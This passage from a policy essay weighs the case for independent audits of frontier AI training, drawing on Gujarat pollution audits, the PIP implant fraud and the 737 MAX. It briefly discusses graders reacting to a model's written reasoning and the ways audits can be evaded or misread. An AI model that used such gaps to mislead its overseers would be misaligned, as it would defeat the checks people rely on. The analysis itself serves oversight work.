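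This objection applies to standards for good alignment, but a standard could require less. It could require a developer to write down its procedure, follow it, keep the evidence and report any departures. Meeting that standard would not mean the model is aligned. Some of the industry wants to start developing standards. OpenAI has said it will work with other leading developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support, and it backed California's two bills on AI auditors.

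The leaks of written reasoning suggest a possible first requirement. Before training, the developer would change the reasoning in a few episodes from every environment and confirm that no grader's score moved by more than its normal variation. It would keep the results and repeat the test whenever it changed a grader. Different assessors could apply this rule in the same way, which they could hardly do with a rule about good values.

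The words "from every environment" matter because a random sample of episodes can miss a leak confined to one environment. Suppose a developer has 500 environments of equal size, and one of them leaks in every episode. An auditor who samples 100 episodes at random from the whole run has an 18% chance of including that environment. Testing one episode from each environment takes five times as many checks, but is almost certain to find the leak if the grader responds to the change. The auditor would still have to compare the developer's list of environments with the training logs, in case the list omits the leaking one.

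## Would certifying training give false assurance or hold back better methods?

Testing every grader for leaks helps only if a standard requires it, a competent assessor does it, and the assessor can report a bad result without losing the client. Critics of AI auditing doubt that all this will happen. Some expect the audits to be worthless, and others think they could do harm by tying developers to today's methods or by persuading people that a model is safe. Auditors in other industries have faced most of these complaints, so there is some evidence about them.

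### No standards and no auditors

In *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, attacked the audit requirement that Illinois went on to enact. The bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody had written any for the safety of frontier models, and nobody licensed or supervised the auditors. NetChoice argued that developers would have to hire auditors who didn't exist to carry out an undefined audit, or risk a penalty of up to $3 million. It also questioned how anyone could apply the bill's wording. It asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe is "unreasonable", and whether "meaningful" human oversight means that a person reviews every decision or every tenth one.

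NetChoice speaks for companies that would rather not be regulated, but people without that interest have noticed the same gap. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law included yearly independent audits. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that the proposal assumed a pool of qualified auditors that barely exists. Settling definitions can also take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) also described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc.

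The shortage is probably worst for training audits. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician and AI auditor, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. A training audit would therefore need people who have built data filters, reward models and reinforcement learning environments at scale, and most of them work for the developers.

Financial auditing also began before it had agreed standards. In 1933, American law started requiring companies that sold shares to the public to provide audited accounts. Five years later, investigators discovered that McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, had invented about $19 million of its assets, including inventory in warehouses that its auditors had never visited. Auditors didn't customarily visit warehouses at the time. In 1939 the profession told auditors to watch clients count their inventory and to confirm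 debts with the customers who owed them, and it adopted general auditing standards in the late 1940s.

So the lack of a standard is not a decisive reason to wait, though early financial audits missed a very large fraud. Accountants also had the advantage of already knowing how to count money. Comparing a list of filtered files with a list of training files is similarly familiar work, and AI auditors could start on it now. Auditors know much less about how to decide whether a risk is "unreasonable", and here NetChoice's complaint is strong. It wanted Illinois to commission a study first and require audits only once the groundwork existed. But few people will train as AI auditors while there are no customers for the audits.

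Khan suggests another way round the shortage, which is to have government staff do the assessments. Governments license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be quicker to organise and easier to keep independent. Governments would still need access to the models, up-to-date methods and people whom the developers also want to hire, usually for more money. Stein (2024) examined nine audit regimes in other industries and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on the industry.

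### When the developer pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year. The best evidence on how much this matters and whether anyone can fix it comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions in three seasons each year. The court that set up the system foresaw the conflict of interest, so auditors could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Even so, audits often sold for less than it cost to take the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

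Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants. About half kept the old system, and the rest got a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
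3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut such readings by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest people. Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

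The old system in Gujarat is a reason to worry about relying on the usual safeguards, because it already limited how long an auditor could keep a client. Such *rotation* is one of the standard remedies that Khan mentions. The Illinois act goes further by banning fees that depend on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, asks that evaluators not be owned by AI companies, not have other significant business with them, and not accept payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator could meet all three conditions and still hope that a mild report would bring another contract.

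Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, and they caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Some of the changes would be hard to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year. Assigning evaluators by lottery would change less with only a few evaluators and about five developers.

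The repeat visits are probably the most useful idea to borrow. If an auditor falsifies five readings and each has a 20% chance of a recheck, the chance that at least one gets rechecked is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

For another team to check an audit of a training run, the developer would have to keep the data and logs, because the run is over. A college checking a pollution audit can return to a chimney that is still smoking. With those records, the team could check an audit of a biology filter by rescoring the same 5,000 documents. If it disagreed with the auditor about whether a model had learned a statement of values, nobody could easily tell who was wrong.

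Several writers want to change how assessors are paid. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, similar to Gujarat's central pool. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both fund and accredit assessors. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that OpenAI's plan is the weakest of three proposals at separating assessors from developers, because developers would hire their own auditors.

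AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues instead for compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. This gives them a real incentive to judge the risk of ordinary accidents well, and such accidents happen often enough for insurers to learn from their mistakes. The incentive is weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer might collect premiums for decades without one and then go bankrupt long before it had paid all the victims.

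Auditors can also lose their independence without any money changing hands. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who work inside a company get a badge and a desk and go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, which makes it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rechecks by people who work off site might reduce that risk while keeping the advantage of having someone on site during training.

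### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. TÜV had assessed the company's quality system and the design of the implants, which called for approved medical silicone. But for years PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, and PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and found the substitution. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

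The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies for medical devices had no general duty, under the rules of the time, to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. Newer EU rules require an unannounced audit, including tests on samples, at least once every five years.

An AI developer could commit much the same fraud by showing an assessor a licensed dataset and training on another, and a certificate for its management system would not protect against this. PIP also shows the risk of relying on evidence that a company has had time to prepare. A laboratory could have exposed PIP's fraud by analysing the gel, but no equally reliable test of a finished model shows whether its developer used a particular newspaper's archive. Methods that tie particular files to the weights, such as commitments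 and replay, therefore matter more for AI than their equivalents did for implants. Inspecting a process can still expose fraud, since inspectors found PIP's industrial silicone once they looked for it.

The regulator of Boeing's 737 MAX relied too much on the manufacturer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. The 737 MAX had flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The safety assessment it had given the FAA still contained the smaller figure, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software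 on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators later found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees approving work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

The parallel is closest when an AI developer reviews its own training and outsiders see only its report. An assessor might approve a plan for reinforcement learning and never learn that staff added 50 environments the following month. In 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated staff and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. A similar duty to report changes in training would help an AI assessor.

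Delegation does not always fail, since the FAA had used it for decades while flying became much safer. An FAA official who had known the new figure and the reliance on one sensor could also have recognised the danger in Boeing's design using established engineering methods. But an AI assessor who knew everything about a reward might still not know what the model would learn from it.

### Rules that outlast the methods

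Standards take years to write, but developers can change their training methods in months. The EU's first AI standard took about three years, and in that time reinforcement learning on long written reasoning went from an experiment to normal practice. A data standard drafted at the start of that period could easily have omitted it.

A certification rule can also block better methods. A rule against grading a model's reasoning during training looks sensible today, but researchers may one day find a way to grade reasoning that makes it more honest. A developer that needed a certificate would then have to choose between using that method and getting certified.

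The usual answer is a *performance-based* rule, which specifies the result and lets developers choose the method. It can apply to a single step of training as well as to the finished model. For example, it might allow no more than one training document in 10,000 to score above 0.8 on a hazard classifier. But the classifier can go out of date too, and a company with a better one might then have to satisfy both.

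Certificates can also go out of date. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, praises a new American scheme that retests AI agents every quarter. A European certificate can last four years. A developer that updated its model every two months would release about 24 versions in that time, and would have to report any change that could affect compliance.

Only some findings about training need an expiry date. If an assessor establishes that certain files produced certain weights, that finding stays true. The judgement that the biology filter was good enough can go out of date, because people learn more about which texts are dangerous. A certificate that recorded the finding and the judgement separately would let an assessor renew the judgement without repeating the whole investigation.

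Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its standards is constantly open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology, and in AI that is usually the companies it regulates. Public consultation protects against this but slows the updates, so regulators can't have rules that are both very quick to change and very hard for companies to capture.

Critics also expect audits to favour large companies. NetChoice argues that start-ups find compliance harder to afford, and Khan compares audits to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier tier. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit would cost at least $1 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 million and 0.02% for one that brings in $5 billion.

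The cost of audits would be small for the developers covered by the federal FRONTIER Act. The bill's yearly audit would apply only to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and three such audits would add about 0.3% to that. The cost would matter much more if customers or insurers began to demand the same audit from a small firm that had fine-tuned someone else's model for hiring.

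### How people read a certificate

A certificate can be accurate and still mislead people. Desai, whose company sells AI assurance, describes an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. Training certificates seem especially likely to be misread this way, because "independently certified training" sounds like a statement about the model.

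Certification could leave customers worse off if it reassures them enough to skip their own tests. In an invented example, 4% of models have a serious fault and a hospital's own trial catches half of them, so the hospital has a 2% chance of using a faulty model. If certification reduces the share of faulty models to 3% and the reassured hospital skips its trial, its chance of using a faulty model rises to 3%, even though fewer models are faulty.

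The assessor could reduce false assurance by stating the assurance level, what the developer withheld, and that nobody had tested whether the model was safe. *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, mentions one commenter's view that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Liability would make auditors more careful, but it would also push them towards narrow questions with firm answers, which are the easiest to read too much into.

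Courts may be among those who read training certificates. According to AI Frontiers, Connecticut has created a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five private verifiers, whose certificates would help developers in lawsuits without fully protecting them. If a certificate covered only a model's training, a company might use it to defend itself over harm the model caused, although nobody has shown that the certified procedure prevents such harm.

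An audit can also give false comfort if nothing happens after a bad result. Miranda Bogen directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, she worries about laws and standards that appear to achieve their goals but don't. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying outside testers can't change companies "without a complementary suite of tools".

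The Gujarat experiment supports her. The regulator there could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it reserved the harshest penalties for plants with the worst readings. That is probably why the dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most once the readings became more accurate. If the regulator had ignored the reports, honest auditing might have improved the data without reducing pollution.

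### Which objections are about training itself?

CDT warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public, neglect the harms that affect people most, or overlook the most important sources of risk. The first two dangers depend largely on how the system is designed. Legislators can decide who chooses the auditor, who pays, who sees the full report, and what happens after a failure. They can also widen the scope beyond the catastrophes that the American proposals focus on, since auditors can check for other harms too.

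It is harder to design certification so that it doesn't overlook important risks. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. Assessing training is even more difficult, because an assessor also has to know which of thousands of decisions affected the model's behaviour.

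A skilled, independent and well-funded assessor with powers to visit unannounced and order corrections would resolve most of the complaints about pay, capture and missing expertise, and would have had a good chance of catching PIP. But that assessor would still depend on the developer having kept its records, and would still lack a tested link between a training procedure and a safe model.
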